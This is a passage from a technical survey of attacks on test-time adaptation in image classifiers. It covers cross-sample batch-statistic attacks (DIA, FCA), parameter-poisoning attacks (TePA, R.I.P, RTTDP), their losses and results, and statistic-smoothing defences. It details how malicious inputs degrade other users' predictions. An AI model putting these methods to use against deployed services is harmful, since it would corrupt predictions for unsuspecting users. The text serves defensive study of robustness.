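A small number of malicious images can cancel the benefit of adapting. TeBN had lowered the error rate by roughly 5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 12 on ImageNet-C. Ten malicious images undo nearly all of that gain on CIFAR-10-C, and on ImageNet-C they raise the error rate on benign inputs above that of the unadapted model. Methods that also update parameters are somewhat less affected. With 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the error rate rises by 24 points for soft pseudo-labelling and 31 for TeBN. DIA's attacker usually ignores the update, though, so the gap may reflect a weakness of the attack.

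### The labels that nobody has

The loss above contains y, the true labels of other people's images, which neither the operator nor an insider has. Rifat and colleagues tested the attack with the model's own predictions instead, using 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10-C, TeBN misclassified 19.98% of the benign images without an attack, 34.11% under DIA with true labels, and 21.04% under DIA with predicted labels. The attack with predicted labels therefore had almost no effect on CIFAR-10-C, and the same was true on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, it added 2.5 points to the error rate, compared with 7.8 with true labels.

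Rifat and colleagues blame noisy predictions, since a model is often wrong on corrupted images. But noise alone can't easily account for the CIFAR-10-C result. The model classifies about 80% of those images correctly, and the attack with true labels made about 18% of those correct answers wrong. If the attack with predictions had changed 18% of all answers, then out of every 100 images it would have made about 14 right answers wrong and at most 4 wrong answers right. The error would have risen by at least 10 points, but it rose by 1.

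The shape of the cross-entropy loss may explain the rest. Its gradient with respect to the model's score for a label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label. An image classified with 99% confidence therefore counts about one-fiftieth as much in the search as one classified with 50% confidence. The search concentrates on uncertain images, which the model most often gets wrong. Moving such an image off its predicted label can correct a mistake as easily as cause one, so the two effects partly cancel.

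Attackers know the labels of their own images, and Su and colleagues used this to rebuild DIA for an attacker who can't see anyone else's inputs. Half of the attacker's images stand in for the benign ones, and the attacker crafts the other half to raise the loss on those stand-ins. This version did much less damage than the original to most adaptation methods. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, error rose from 60% to 75% for TENT and from 47% to 68% for robust pseudo-labelling, but by less than 2 points for each of the other five methods.

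At least one attack needs neither labels nor gradients. Test-time training (TTT) adapts a model by training it on an unrelated task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. Wu and colleagues disrupted this task by adding images turned by 180 degrees to the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 such images in a batch of 200 raised the benign error rate from 14.5% to 25.4%. The network used group normalisation, so the damage must have come through the parameter update.

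### Splitting the risk

Rifat and colleagues' own attack, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), works without labels. They derive it from the robust risk, the chance that a model gets an input wrong either as it stands or after some small change. Write F(x) for the label the model predicts. Their theorem splits the robust risk R into natural risk and boundary risk:

R = P(F(x) ≠ y) + P(some x̃ within ε of x has F(x̃) ≠ F(x)) · P(F(x) = y)

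The first term is the natural risk. The second is the boundary risk, written as the chance that a small change can flip the prediction, times the chance that the prediction was right. Rifat and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker should cause errors on unaltered inputs, make predictions easy to flip, and give most weight to inputs that the model probably gets right.

The last step of the proof has a gap. Boundary risk is the chance that an input is both easy to flip and correctly classified. The theorem replaces it with the product of the two separate probabilities, which is valid only if the two properties are independent. But inputs near a decision boundary are both easier to flip and more often misclassified. Suppose half the inputs are far from a decision boundary, with a 95% chance of being classified correctly and a 10% chance of being easy to flip, and the other half are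 near one, with chances of 50% and 90%. The true boundary risk is 0.5 · 0.95 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.27, while the theorem gives 0.725 · 0.5 = 0.36.

The error in the proof's last step does little harm to the attack, whose loss weights each input separately, as the proof does before that step. Using boundary risk at all is a bigger stretch, because it concerns small changes to the input x, and a cross-sample attack leaves x unchanged. The attacker can instead raise the natural risk of the adapted model for benign users. Boundary risk applies only by analogy, since a shift in the batch statistics moves an image's features much as a small change to the image would.

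### Neural collapse and the three losses

To raise these risks without labels, Rifat and colleagues turn to neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. It appears late in training, in the features that a network passes to its final classification layer. Three parts of it matter here:

- The features of all images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
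- The class means all end up at the same distance from the global mean, the average over all images.
- Choosing the most probable class becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

If a network behaves this way, an attacker can cause errors by moving an image's features away from its class mean, and no label appears in that goal. Write h(x; θ) for the features of a benign image x before the model adapts and h(x; θ*) for its features afterwards. FCA uses three losses, each summed over the benign images:

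L_nc = Σ d(h(x; θ), μ_ĉ)

L_col = Σ d(h(x; θ), μ_G)

L_sc = Σ d(h(x; θ), h(x; θ*))

Here d is a distance, μ_ĉ is the average feature vector of the images that the model assigns to the same class as x, and μ_G is the average over the batch. The attacker maximises

L = L_nc − L_col + p · L_sc

where p is the probability that the model gives its own prediction for x. Because L_nc has a plus sign, the search pushes each image away from the centre of its predicted class. The minus sign on L_col pulls images towards the global mean, where classes are hard to tell apart. L_sc rewards any change that adaptation makes to an image's features, in whatever direction, and p gives more weight to confident predictions.

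(Rifat and colleagues say that they use cosine similarity for d. That quantity is largest when two vectors point the same way, so the signs work only if d is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.)

The search resembles DIA's. In each of 100 steps, the attacker adds the current perturbation to the malicious images, runs the service's adaptation method on the batch, compares the benign features before and after, and moves every malicious pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises L. The attacker then clips the total change to 8/255. Because each step runs the service's adaptation method, the attacker has to know which method the service uses.

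### How much damage FCA does

Rifat and colleagues tested FCA with 40 malicious images in each batch of 200. They used a ResNet-32 on all five severities of the CIFAR benchmarks and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 3. The table shows benign error under TeBN. The attacker knows the model's current parameters, except in the last column.

| Benchmark | No attack | DIA, true labels | DIA, predictions as labels | FCA | FCA, grey-box |
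|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 64.2% | 52.2% | 64.0% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 51.1% | 49.0% |

TENT and three later methods that also update parameters give similar results. On CIFAR-10-C, FCA beats DIA with true labels by 3 to 5 points on all five methods. On CIFAR-100-C the two are within half a point of each other, and on ImageNet-C FCA trails by up to 2 points.

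FCA can beat DIA even though only DIA uses labels. DIA maximises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. Cross-entropy keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so part of DIA's optimisation can go towards images that the model already gets wrong. The distances in FCA, by contrast, are bounded.

Both attacks look much weaker on ImageNet-C in Rifat and colleagues' tests than DIA did in Wu and colleagues' tests. Wu and colleagues added 31 points to the error rate with 20 malicious images, while 40 images add fewer than 8 here. Rifat and colleagues limited the pixel changes, searched for 100 steps instead of 500 and attacked a ResNet-50 with different weights. They didn't test these differences one at a time, but the pixel limit probably explains much of the gap, since it also doubled the number of images needed for a near-certain targeted attack on ImageNet-C.

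On CIFAR-10-C, FCA raises benign error by about one point for each 1% of the batch the attacker controls, nearly the same rate as in Wu and colleagues' results. Under TeBN, benign error reached 25.1%, 31.2% and 49.8% when the attacker controlled 5%, 10% and 40% of the batch. Error under DIA with true labels was 2 to 5 points lower each time.

The choice of network matters more. Under FCA, the error of MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones, rose from 54.2% to 71.4% on ImageNet-C, more than twice the ResNet-50's increase. The error of a Wide ResNet-28 trained with AugMix rose from 15.4% to 24.3% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training helped most, limiting the increase to about 2 points on CIFAR-10-C, but on CIFAR-100-C the adversarially trained model misclassified 42% of images without any attack, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. FCA also remained largely effective against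 median normalisation and filters that discard uncertain inputs.

### What makes it work without labels

Rifat and colleagues ran FCA with each part of the loss alone and in combination. The table shows the results for TeBN on CIFAR-10-C, where the error without an attack is 19.98%.

| Losses used | Benign error |
|---|---|
| Distance from class centre (L_nc) | 21.21% |
| Closeness to global mean (L_col) | 23.22% |
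| L_nc and L_col | 23.24% |
| Feature change (L_sc) | 34.33% |
| L_sc and L_col | 35.91% |
| L_sc and L_nc | 37.91% |
| All three | 38.87% |

The feature-change loss alone adds 14 of the 19 points, which already matches DIA with true labels. It also depends least on neural collapse, since it uses neither class centres nor a global mean. The attacker makes the malicious images move everyone else's features as far as possible. A large move in almost any direction is likely to make a correct prediction wrong, and it seldom makes a wrong prediction right, so the attacker doesn't need to know which predictions are correct. Weighting by p concentrates the attack on predictions that are probably correct, whereas the pseudo-label version of DIA concentrates on the doubtful ones.

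The two losses built on neural collapse are less well justified, partly because each class has few images in a batch. In an ImageNet-C batch of 200 images spread over 1,000 classes, most images are alone in their predicted class (more than 80% if the predictions were spread evenly). The "class centre" of such an image is the image itself, so its distance from the centre is zero and adds nothing to the loss. Rifat and colleagues recognise that centres estimated from few images and possibly wrong predictions are unreliable, and added L_col to compensate. They also tested FCA with a smaller batch on CIFAR-100-C. Under TeBN, FCA and DIA were level at 200 images, and FCA was 2 points behind at 64 (69.0% against 70.9%). The gap is small, as one would expect if the centres contribute little.

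The other problem is that neural collapse describes training images, while FCA's attacker deals with corrupted test images. In a trained network, an image's features line up with the final layer's weights for its class. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how corruption affects this alignment in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*. On ImageNet-C with heavy noise or snow, the features of misclassified images had moved away from the weights of their true class and towards those of a wrong one, and the gap widened with severity. The nearest centre for those images belongs to the wrong class, so pushing them away from it may help the model classify them correctly. Chen, Du and colleagues also point out that nobody can compute true class means from small unlabelled batches. Their comparison with the final layer's weights suggests that an attacker could easily improve the attack by using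 those weights instead of estimated centres, because anyone with the model has them for every class.

*ADA*, an earlier attack by Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues, from the same group as FCA, relied almost entirely on the global mean. It targeted models that identify the type of modulation in a radio signal, with 24 types and batches of 64. Its loss pulls the features of benign signals towards the centre of the batch, and a second term raises the model's confidence on the malicious signals so that filters let them through. With 20% of the signals altered, accuracy fell by up to 20.3 points more than under DIA, but by only about 3 points more when the adaptation method discarded uncertain inputs. ADA did much better than L_col alone does on CIFAR-10-C, but it is hard to tell why because the data, networks and perturbation limits all differ. The attack was also stronger on clean signals than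 on noisy ones, perhaps because a model that is usually right has more accuracy to lose. Wu and colleagues found the reverse for targeted attacks on images.

### Without the current parameters

In the grey-box version of FCA, the attacker has only the source model. Benign error on CIFAR-10-C under TeBN reaches 36.03% instead of 38.87%, and Rifat and colleagues put the typical loss at about 2 points. The two TeBN results should match, because TeBN never changes the learned parameters. Yet the drop is smaller for TENT, which does change them (37.95% to 35.98%). Something else must have differed between the two tests, so they don't cleanly measure how much the attacker gains from knowing the current parameters. They do show that an attacker can still raise benign error without them, at least when every other assumption holds.

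One of those assumptions is that the attacker sees the other users' images, because all three losses are sums over R. Su and colleagues object that images optimised against one set of benign inputs may be tailored to that batch, which would overstate the danger to users whose inputs the attacker can't see. The objection applies to FCA as much as to DIA. Nguyen and Nguyen came closest to testing an attack without this access by computing FCA's loss on the attacker's own images, but they targeted only images that carried a trigger.

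## Poisoning the parameter update and the batches that follow

After each batch, the model throws away the means and variances that DIA and FCA distort. TENT and the pseudo-label methods keep the new values of γ and β, however, and every image in the batch helps to set them. For a batch of n images, TENT's update is

θ ← θ − (η / n) · Σ ∂Hᵢ/∂θ

where Hᵢ is the entropy of the prediction on image i. An attacker who supplies 20% of the images supplies 20% of the terms in the sum. The new parameters apply to everyone, including a user whose photograph arrives an hour later in a batch with no malicious images.

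### How far one update moves the model

The size of this effect is easy to work out for a classifier with two classes. Suppose the model turns each image into a single number s, called a logit, and gives class A the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). The entropy changes with p at the rate −s, and p changes with s at the rate p(1 − p), so

∂H/∂s = −s · p(1 − p)

TENT steps against this gradient, raising s when s is positive and lowering it when s is negative, which makes every prediction more extreme. The table shows how strongly a single image affects the update.

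| Probability of class A | Entropy | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Now suppose the model adds the same bias to every image's logit, and TENT updates that bias. The attacker supplies 20% of the batch, and each malicious image has p ≈ 0.82, where the pull is strongest. If the benign images' gradients cancel out, the average gradient is 0.2 × 0.224 ≈ 0.045. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the bias by about 0.0045. To flip a victim whose logit is −0.4, the attacker would need about 90 such batches. With TENT's usual step size of 0.001, it would take about 9,000. By contrast, ten large malicious values in the worked example for the batch statistics flipped a victim at 0.4 within one batch. (A real network has thousands of shared scales and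 shifts whose effects can add up, so one bias understates the danger.)

The shift in the bias remains after the attacker leaves, and benign images may increase it. If the logits of benign images follow a bell curve centred on zero before the attack, their gradients cancel. Once the attack has raised the bias, more of these images fall on the class A side, and on average their updates raise the bias further.

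The table also qualifies a common explanation of these attacks, given by Su and colleagues, that malicious images with high entropy cause large gradients. They do in comparison with images that get very confident predictions, but an image at maximum entropy has no effect, because TENT has no leading class to favour. The same holds with more classes. If a ten-class model gives one class a probability p and divides the rest equally, the pull on the leading class peaks when p is about two thirds and vanishes when all ten are equal. Attacks that maximise entropy probably work because their images never reach a perfect tie on the service's own model.

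### TePA

The attacker in TePA never sees the service's model. Cong and colleagues have the attacker train a substitute, or surrogate, on similar data and craft the malicious images against that. In their tests, the service runs a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. To attack TENT, the attacker trains a VGG-11, a different architecture, on 70,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR size. They then take an ordinary image x and solve

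maximise over δ: H(f_s(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f_s is the surrogate and ε is 32/255, four times the usual budget. The search takes 200 steps and randomly resizes the image along the way, which keeps the perturbation from depending too closely on the surrogate. It needs no labels and no contact with the service, so the attacker can prepare everything in advance.

In the main experiments, all the malicious images arrive before any benign ones. Cong and colleagues then measure accuracy on 1,000 benign images, in batches that contain no malicious images. For TENT, the batch statistics are clean, so any loss of accuracy must come from the altered parameters.

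The attack works, but slowly. After 40 malicious batches of 200 images, TENT on a ResNet-18 had lost 12.5 points of accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 15.2 on low-contrast ones, while robust pseudo-labelling had lost 7.7 and 10.1. On a CIFAR-100 model, TENT lost about 20 points. The attacker used 8,000 images, whereas in tests by Rifat and colleagues, DIA raised TeBN's error on CIFAR-10-C by 14 points with 40 images in the right batch.

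Cong and colleagues also report a much sharper fall in accuracy, from 76.2% to 41.8% after only ten malicious images, for DUA, an adaptation method that computes no gradients. DUA keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics and updates it after every image, using 64 altered copies of that image. The attacker only adds random noise to some photographs. Under the settings in the paper, the average gives the first few images nearly 10% weight each, so after ten malicious images more than half of it comes from the attacker. Poisoning persistent batch statistics therefore causes lasting damage faster than poisoning the gradient, at least while each new image has a high weight.

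Test-time training (TTT), the rotation-prediction method, was also more fragile than TENT. The attacker perturbs each image to raise the rotation loss at all four possible angles. With 100 such images, accuracy on images with heavy glass blur fell to 27.0%, compared with 61.9% for the unadapted model. Cong and colleagues think TTT is more fragile because it changes the whole feature extractor after each image, while TENT changes only γ and β.

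An attacker can't normally choose to send their images first, so malicious images were also mixed into the stream at random. When 20% of the images in 40 batches were malicious, TENT's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on clean images, 4.9 on foggy ones, 6.6 on blurred ones and 11.6 on low-contrast ones. Adapting to benign images beforehand gave little protection. For TTT, 5,000 benign images raised accuracy on blurred images by 8.5 points, and 100 malicious ones then lowered it by 22.6.

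Benign images that arrive afterwards repair the damage. DUA's accuracy on blurred images returned to about 66% after 500 benign images, whether 50 or 500 malicious ones had come before, because DUA's averaging had by then shrunk the attacker's contribution to roughly 8%. When 500 benign images came first and 500 malicious ones last, accuracy was 44%. The other methods followed broadly the same pattern, and Cong and colleagues concede that a model will inevitably recover from their attack. How much harm the attack does depends on who submits images while the model is still recovering.

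### Instant and cumulative attacks

Park and colleagues distinguish instant attacks, which change predictions in the batch that contains the malicious inputs, from cumulative attacks, which change what the model carries forward and so worsen its predictions over later batches. DIA against TeBN is purely instant because TeBN carries nothing forward, while TePA against TENT is cumulative. A single malicious batch can have both effects on TENT, which uses the batch's statistics immediately and keeps the updated parameters.

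Resetting the model to the source parameters removes all the damage from a cumulative attack but does nothing against an instant one. If the operator resets after every batch, the attacker can't build up any change. Rifat and colleagues conclude that threats like TePA disappear when the operator resets often enough, and they give this as a reason to study attacks that succeed within one batch.

But frequent resets can cancel the benefit of adapting. With TENT's default order, in which the model predicts before it updates, a reset after every batch would reduce TENT to plain TeBN, because no update would ever affect a prediction. Even resets many batches apart can reduce accuracy. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares several intervals on long streams without an attacker, at three levels of difficulty. Its own adaptation method averaged 7.7% accuracy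 with a reset every 1,000 steps and about 35% with one every 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000. Resetting only when the model seemed close to collapse gave 38.3%. An operator who chose the interval for accuracy alone would therefore leave thousands of steps between resets, far more than the 40 batches in Cong and colleagues' tests.

Some adaptation methods reset continuously instead. *RDumb* (2023) notes that CoTTA returns 0.1% of its weights to their original values at every step. This limits the model's drift without ever erasing everything it has learned.

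### Repeating the model's own mistakes

An attacker can do cumulative damage without changing any pixels. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) describe an attacker who has some labelled images of one class, sends them to the service and keeps resending the ones it misclassifies. A method that learns from its own predictions treats each wrong label as correct, so every repetition makes the model more confident in the mistake.

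Many methods also train on randomly altered copies of each image, which spreads the wrong label to similar images. The boundary between the classes moves into the victim class, the model misclassifies more of that class, and the attacker has more mistakes to send back. Eventually the model collapses, and its probability of predicting a class falls to zero although images of that class still arrive. Hoang and colleagues say that a collapsed model can't recover without a full reset. In contrast, later benign images repaired the damage caused by TePA.

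The attack ran for 500 rounds with batches of 64 images corrupted by impulse noise, and was repeated with ten victim classes. The attacker knew nothing about the model or the adaptation method and saw only the predicted labels. The table gives the error averaged over the 500 rounds. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the source parameters. ROID blends the adapted model with the source model after each update. RoTTA and TRIBE are more recent methods designed for changing conditions.

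| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9% | 72.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% | 55.0% | 36.1% | 56.9% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% | 58.7% | 37.5% | 53.5% |

On CIFAR-100-C, the attack raised ROID's error by 18 points. Failing to recognise the victim class alone would add only about one point, so the damage reached many other classes. On the same benchmark, the attack moved every method in the table except CoTTA from a lower error than the unadapted model to a higher one. On ImageNet-C, it added at most 7 points.

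Hoang and colleagues say that the attack can succeed only if the method trains on altered copies. Their simulations on a very simple classifier support this, as do tests in which stronger alterations led to more damage. But EATA doesn't train on altered copies, and its error still rose by 13 points on CIFAR-100-C. The alterations evidently increase the damage but aren't strictly necessary.

The attacker needs little knowledge but must send a lot of traffic. Someone has to label the images or check the answers by hand, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must occupy the stream for a long time. Sending the same photographs to a service hundreds of times is also easy to notice. But a user could accidentally cause a milder version of the attack by resubmitting a picture after getting a wrong answer.

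### What counts as a realistic attack

Hoang and colleagues removed almost every assumption about what the attacker knows. Su and colleagues, whose attack is RTTDP, chose a middle course and set out conditions for a realistic one:

- The attacker knows the architecture and the source model's parameters, which are often public, but not the current parameters.
- The attacker sees only their own images and the answers to them.
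- The malicious images arrive while the service is adapting to other users' images, not all beforehand.
- Every image the attacker submits counts towards a fixed share of the stream.

By these standards, DIA fails on knowledge of the model and of other users' images, and TePA's main experiments fail on timing. Su and colleagues then built an attack that meets all the conditions. It keeps a private copy of the model up to date and crafts each new set of images on that copy:

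1. The attacker starts with the source model as a surrogate.
2. The attacker crafts a batch of malicious images with 40 gradient steps on the surrogate, submits them and records the probabilities that the service returns.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate for ten steps to give the same probabilities on those images. The loss is the average of the KL divergence from the service's predictions to the surrogate's and the divergence in the other direction.
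4. The attacker crafts the next batch on the updated surrogate.

The service's normal answers thus reveal how its parameters have changed. The 40 crafting steps don't involve the service, so they don't raise any alarm. However, step 3 needs the full list of probabilities, and a service that returns only the top label would reveal much less.

### Keeping the malicious features ordinary

The attacker's images have to change the model in a way that harms its predictions on images the attacker has never seen. Su and colleagues see two problems with the stand-in images in their rebuilt version of DIA. The malicious images could simply distort the normalisation of those stand-ins, which has little effect once the two groups are in different batches. The stand-ins would also use up half of the attacker's queries.

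They therefore drop the stand-ins and optimise a loss on the malicious images themselves:

minimise over M: average of L_atk(x) over M + (1/L) · Σ λ_l · D_l

L_atk is the attack loss, computed on the surrogate, and L is the number of layers. D_l is the feature penalty that also helps disguise the images. It is the KL divergence between two Gaussians, one fitted to the features of the original photograph and the other to those of its malicious version, both taken just before normalisation layer l. Each weight λ_l starts at zero and grows as long as the features differ.

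The reasoning behind the penalty is that an error the model learns from images with ordinary features should carry over to ordinary images. Su and colleagues support this with a result from learning theory, that a loss measured on one sample predicts the loss on another sample from the same distribution. The result applies only loosely here, because matching the mean and covariance at each layer doesn't make two distributions identical, and because the images keep changing to lower that same loss. Their experiments are better evidence for the penalty.

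### Two kinds of wrong lesson

RTTDP uses two attack losses. The high-entropy version, called NHE, sets a target that gives the true class zero probability and divides the probability equally among the other classes. With ten classes, each wrong class gets about 11%. TePA's loss treats all classes alike, so it may leave the true class with the highest score. NHE's target puts the true class last, and TENT's update then lowers its score further and raises the scores of the wrong classes. As in the two-class example, an image that reached the target exactly would have no effect, so NHE also depends on the image falling slightly short of it.

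High-entropy images are easy to filter out, so the balanced low-entropy version, BLE, makes the model confidently wrong. BLE assigns each true class a different wrong class to keep the errors from concentrating in one label. The attacker keeps a running table of how much probability the model gives to class q when the true class is k, and chooses the one-to-one assignment with the largest total probability. If the model often confuses cats with dogs and trucks with cars, BLE pushes images of cats toward the label "dog" and images of trucks toward the label "car". Both losses need true labels, but only for the attacker's own images.

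### Results on CIFAR-10-C

Su and colleagues tested RTTDP at corruption severity 5 on models that adapted continuously, without resets, as the corruption changed. Half of the stream was malicious. They describe placing the malicious images between the benign batches, so the damage comes mainly through the parameters. They also adapted earlier attacks to the same rules. The table gives the benign error rate in percent. TTAC aligns the model's features with those of the training data, and SAR is a variant of TENT that ignores unreliable inputs and looks for parameters where small changes have little effect.

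| Attack | TENT | Robust pseudo-labels | EATA | TTAC | SAR | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| DIA, adapted | 26.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| TePA, adapted | 33.8 | 22.4 | 23.4 | 17.8 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 18.8 |
| Maximum cross-entropy | 18.6 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| BLE | 54.1 | 52.0 | 45.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 18.1 | 19.1 |
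| NHE | 73.9 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 17.0 |

Under NHE, TENT's error rises from 19.7% to 73.9%, far above the unadapted model's 43.8%. NHE changes the error of CoTTA and ROID by only about one point. BLE affects them slightly more, changing their error by 1.7 and 2.7 points respectively. Methods that filter out uncertain inputs, such as EATA, resist NHE better than BLE.

Images crafted to fool the model themselves, by maximising the cross-entropy, barely affect predictions on other users' images and even lower TENT's error slightly. The attack that Chen and colleagues designed against adapting models is more effective, but it produces an average error of 25% across TENT, EATA, SAR and ROID, compared with 36% for either of the new losses.

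The other benchmarks show a similar split between methods. On CIFAR-100-C, NHE raised TENT's error from 60% to 92% and SAR's from 32% to 56%, while neither new loss added more than 3.2 points to CoTTA's or ROID's. Even before the attack, TENT's error was higher than the unadapted model's 46%. On ImageNet-C, NHE raised TENT's error from 63% to 78%, still below the unadapted model's 82%. Plain cross-entropy was the strongest attack on CoTTA and ROID there, adding about 6 points to each one's error.

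Poisoning in a short burst works about as well as poisoning spread over time. When Su and colleagues concentrated the malicious images in a short period, the seven methods' average error under NHE was 36.8%, compared with 36.3% when they spread the same number of images evenly.

The attacker's share matters much more. When the attacker controlled 10% of the stream, NHE raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C to 39.2%, and at 20% it raised the error to 62.2%. BLE was the stronger attack on EATA at these shares, but raised its error to only 22.2% and 28.3%. SAR's error stayed within 3 points of normal under both losses at either share. An attacker with a modest share can therefore badly degrade TENT over time, while the methods that restrict or correct their updates lose little accuracy.

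### Does the attacker need the current parameters?

To find out how much the surrogate contributes, Su and colleagues crafted the same attacks on the source model and on the service's current model. The table shows benign error on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over TENT, EATA and SAR, which is 18.9% without an attack.

| Model used for crafting | BLE, no feature penalty | BLE with penalty | NHE, no feature penalty | NHE with penalty |
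|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 19.3% | 27.7% | 35.4% | 26.4% |
| Surrogate | 20.0% | 42.0% | 38.1% | 42.7% |
| Current model | 23.5% | 45.5% | 37.8% | 42.5% |

With the feature penalty, the surrogate works nearly as well for the attacker as the current model and much better than the source model. Keeping the current parameters secret therefore offers little protection as long as the service returns its probabilities. Without the penalty, BLE hardly works, whichever model the attacker uses.

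The results of Su and colleagues include exceptions to their claim that the surrogate consistently beats the source model. On CIFAR-100-C, NHE without the penalty averaged 54.5% error when crafted on the source model and 48.4% on the surrogate. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the attack reached 63.0% error using the source model alone, again without the penalty. So an attacker can do serious damage to a method as vulnerable as TENT without using the service's outputs.

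### Have earlier attacks overstated the risk?

Su and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overstated the danger by granting attackers too much. Rifat and colleagues agree that adaptation methods look fairly robust once the attacker lacks other people's labels, but use FCA to argue that the risk remains. The two groups tested different things:

| | RTTDP | FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Source model and the service's answers | Current parameters, or only the source model in one variant |
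| Sees other users' images | No | Yes |
| Attacker's share | Half of the stream, with some tests at 10% and 20% | 20% of each batch |
| Largest pixel change | 0.3, or about 77/255 | 8/255 |
| Where the harm appears | Mainly in batches after the malicious ones | In the same batch |
| Methods that average parameters or blend in the source model | CoTTA and ROID | None |

RTTDP limits the attacker's knowledge more strictly but allows more in every other respect. Its pixel change of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual limit. Su and colleagues argue that heavy corruption makes the perturbation less noticeable, but such a large change hardly fits a protocol meant to be realistic. An attacker who supplies half of the stream would also be as conspicuous as in the trigger attack. CoTTA and ROID withstood the attack on CIFAR-10-C despite these advantages, which makes their robustness in that test more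 convincing.

The adapted version of DIA's weak results show that images made for an instant attack don't do much lasting harm, but not that the danger of the original attack was exaggerated. DIA works by sharing a batch with its victims, and the protocol puts most of the malicious images in other batches. It is still fair to object that the original relies on access to other people's images.

FCA's results support the same distinction. FCA added about 18 points to the error of TENT, EATA and SAR alike, and slightly more to that of TeBN, which has no parameter update to poison. It must therefore work almost entirely through the batch statistics. RTTDP's effects vary much more between methods. With 20% of the stream malicious, its stronger loss added 42 points to TENT's error, 11 to EATA's and 2 to SAR's. Ignoring unreliable inputs and taking careful update steps protects a method's parameters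 but not the shared batch statistics.

Su and colleagues' conclusion is sound for cumulative attacks on methods that limit their own drift, though a method that resists one such attack can still be vulnerable to another. Hoang and colleagues' attack, which repeats the model's mistakes, raised ROID's error by 9 points on CIFAR-10-C, where RTTDP had raised it by less than 3. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because their attacker dominated the stream. The same tests make the danger to TENT look worse than before, because an attacker with no access to its parameters or to other users' images left it less accurate than a model that never adapted.

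## Defences that protect the batch statistics

DIA and FCA distort the batch mean and variance, so most defences against them change how each BN layer computes these statistics. Another option is to leave the layers unchanged and start from a source model that is more robust to distorted statistics.

### Mixing in the training statistics

Someone who only submits test inputs can't alter the stored training statistics. Wu and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of the stored values and the current ones:

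μ̄ = τ · μ_train + (1 − τ) · μ_batch

σ̄² = τ · σ²_train + (1 − τ) · σ²_batch

The smoothing factor τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the layer is plain TeBN, and at τ = 1 it uses only the training statistics. The paper's main text reverses these two extremes, but its formula and appendix match the description here. Other researchers had already used the same average to stabilise the statistics of small batches.

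In the example with ten malicious values of 10 in a batch of 200, the batch mean of 0.5 and variance of 5.70 turned a victim's 0.4 into −0.04. If the training mean is 0, the training variance is 1 and τ is 0.6, the smoothed mean is 0.2, the smoothed variance is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 5.70 = 2.88, and σ̄ is about 1.70. The victim's value becomes (0.4 − 0.2) / 1.70 = 0.12, so its sign and the victim's label don't change.

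Smoothing makes the attack more expensive without ruling it out. The derivative of the victim's output with respect to a malicious value m is now

∂f/∂m = −(1 − τ) · (w / nσ̄) · [1 + (x − μ̄)(m − μ) / σ̄²]

where μ is still the batch mean. The new factor 1 − τ is 0.4 here, and it reaches zero only at τ = 1. To flip the victim's 0.4, an attacker with ten values now has to push them above 20, where 8 was enough before. With values of 10, the attacker needs more than 20 of them instead of more than 8.

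The example also makes the defence look better than it is, because it assumes that the training statistics are exactly right for the benign inputs. If they were, the model would not need to adapt. In the earlier example of foggy images, a channel's mean falls from 2 in training to 1 in fog, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5. Batch statistics correctly normalise a strong edge of 1.5 to +1. With τ = 0.6, the mean is 1.6 and σ̄ is 0.84, so the same edge becomes −0.12, which is weaker than average, even without an attacker.

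Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted-image benchmarks was highest at about τ = 0.5, typically around 2 points above TeBN, and dropped sharply above τ = 0.7. At τ = 1, inputs no longer affect each other through the statistics, but TeBN becomes the unadapted source model and loses all its accuracy gain. Methods that also update parameters lose their gain too. Their accuracy falls by roughly 15% to 50%, depending on the benchmark, and they can still be attacked through the parameter update.

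Wu and colleagues recommend τ = 0.6. With that setting and adversarially trained source models, the targeted attack succeeded only about 20% of the time on ImageNet-C when 20 of 200 images were malicious. On the CIFAR benchmarks, with 40 malicious images, smoothing lowered the success rate against an ordinary model by about 30 percentage points, from close to 100%.

### Training statistics in the last layers

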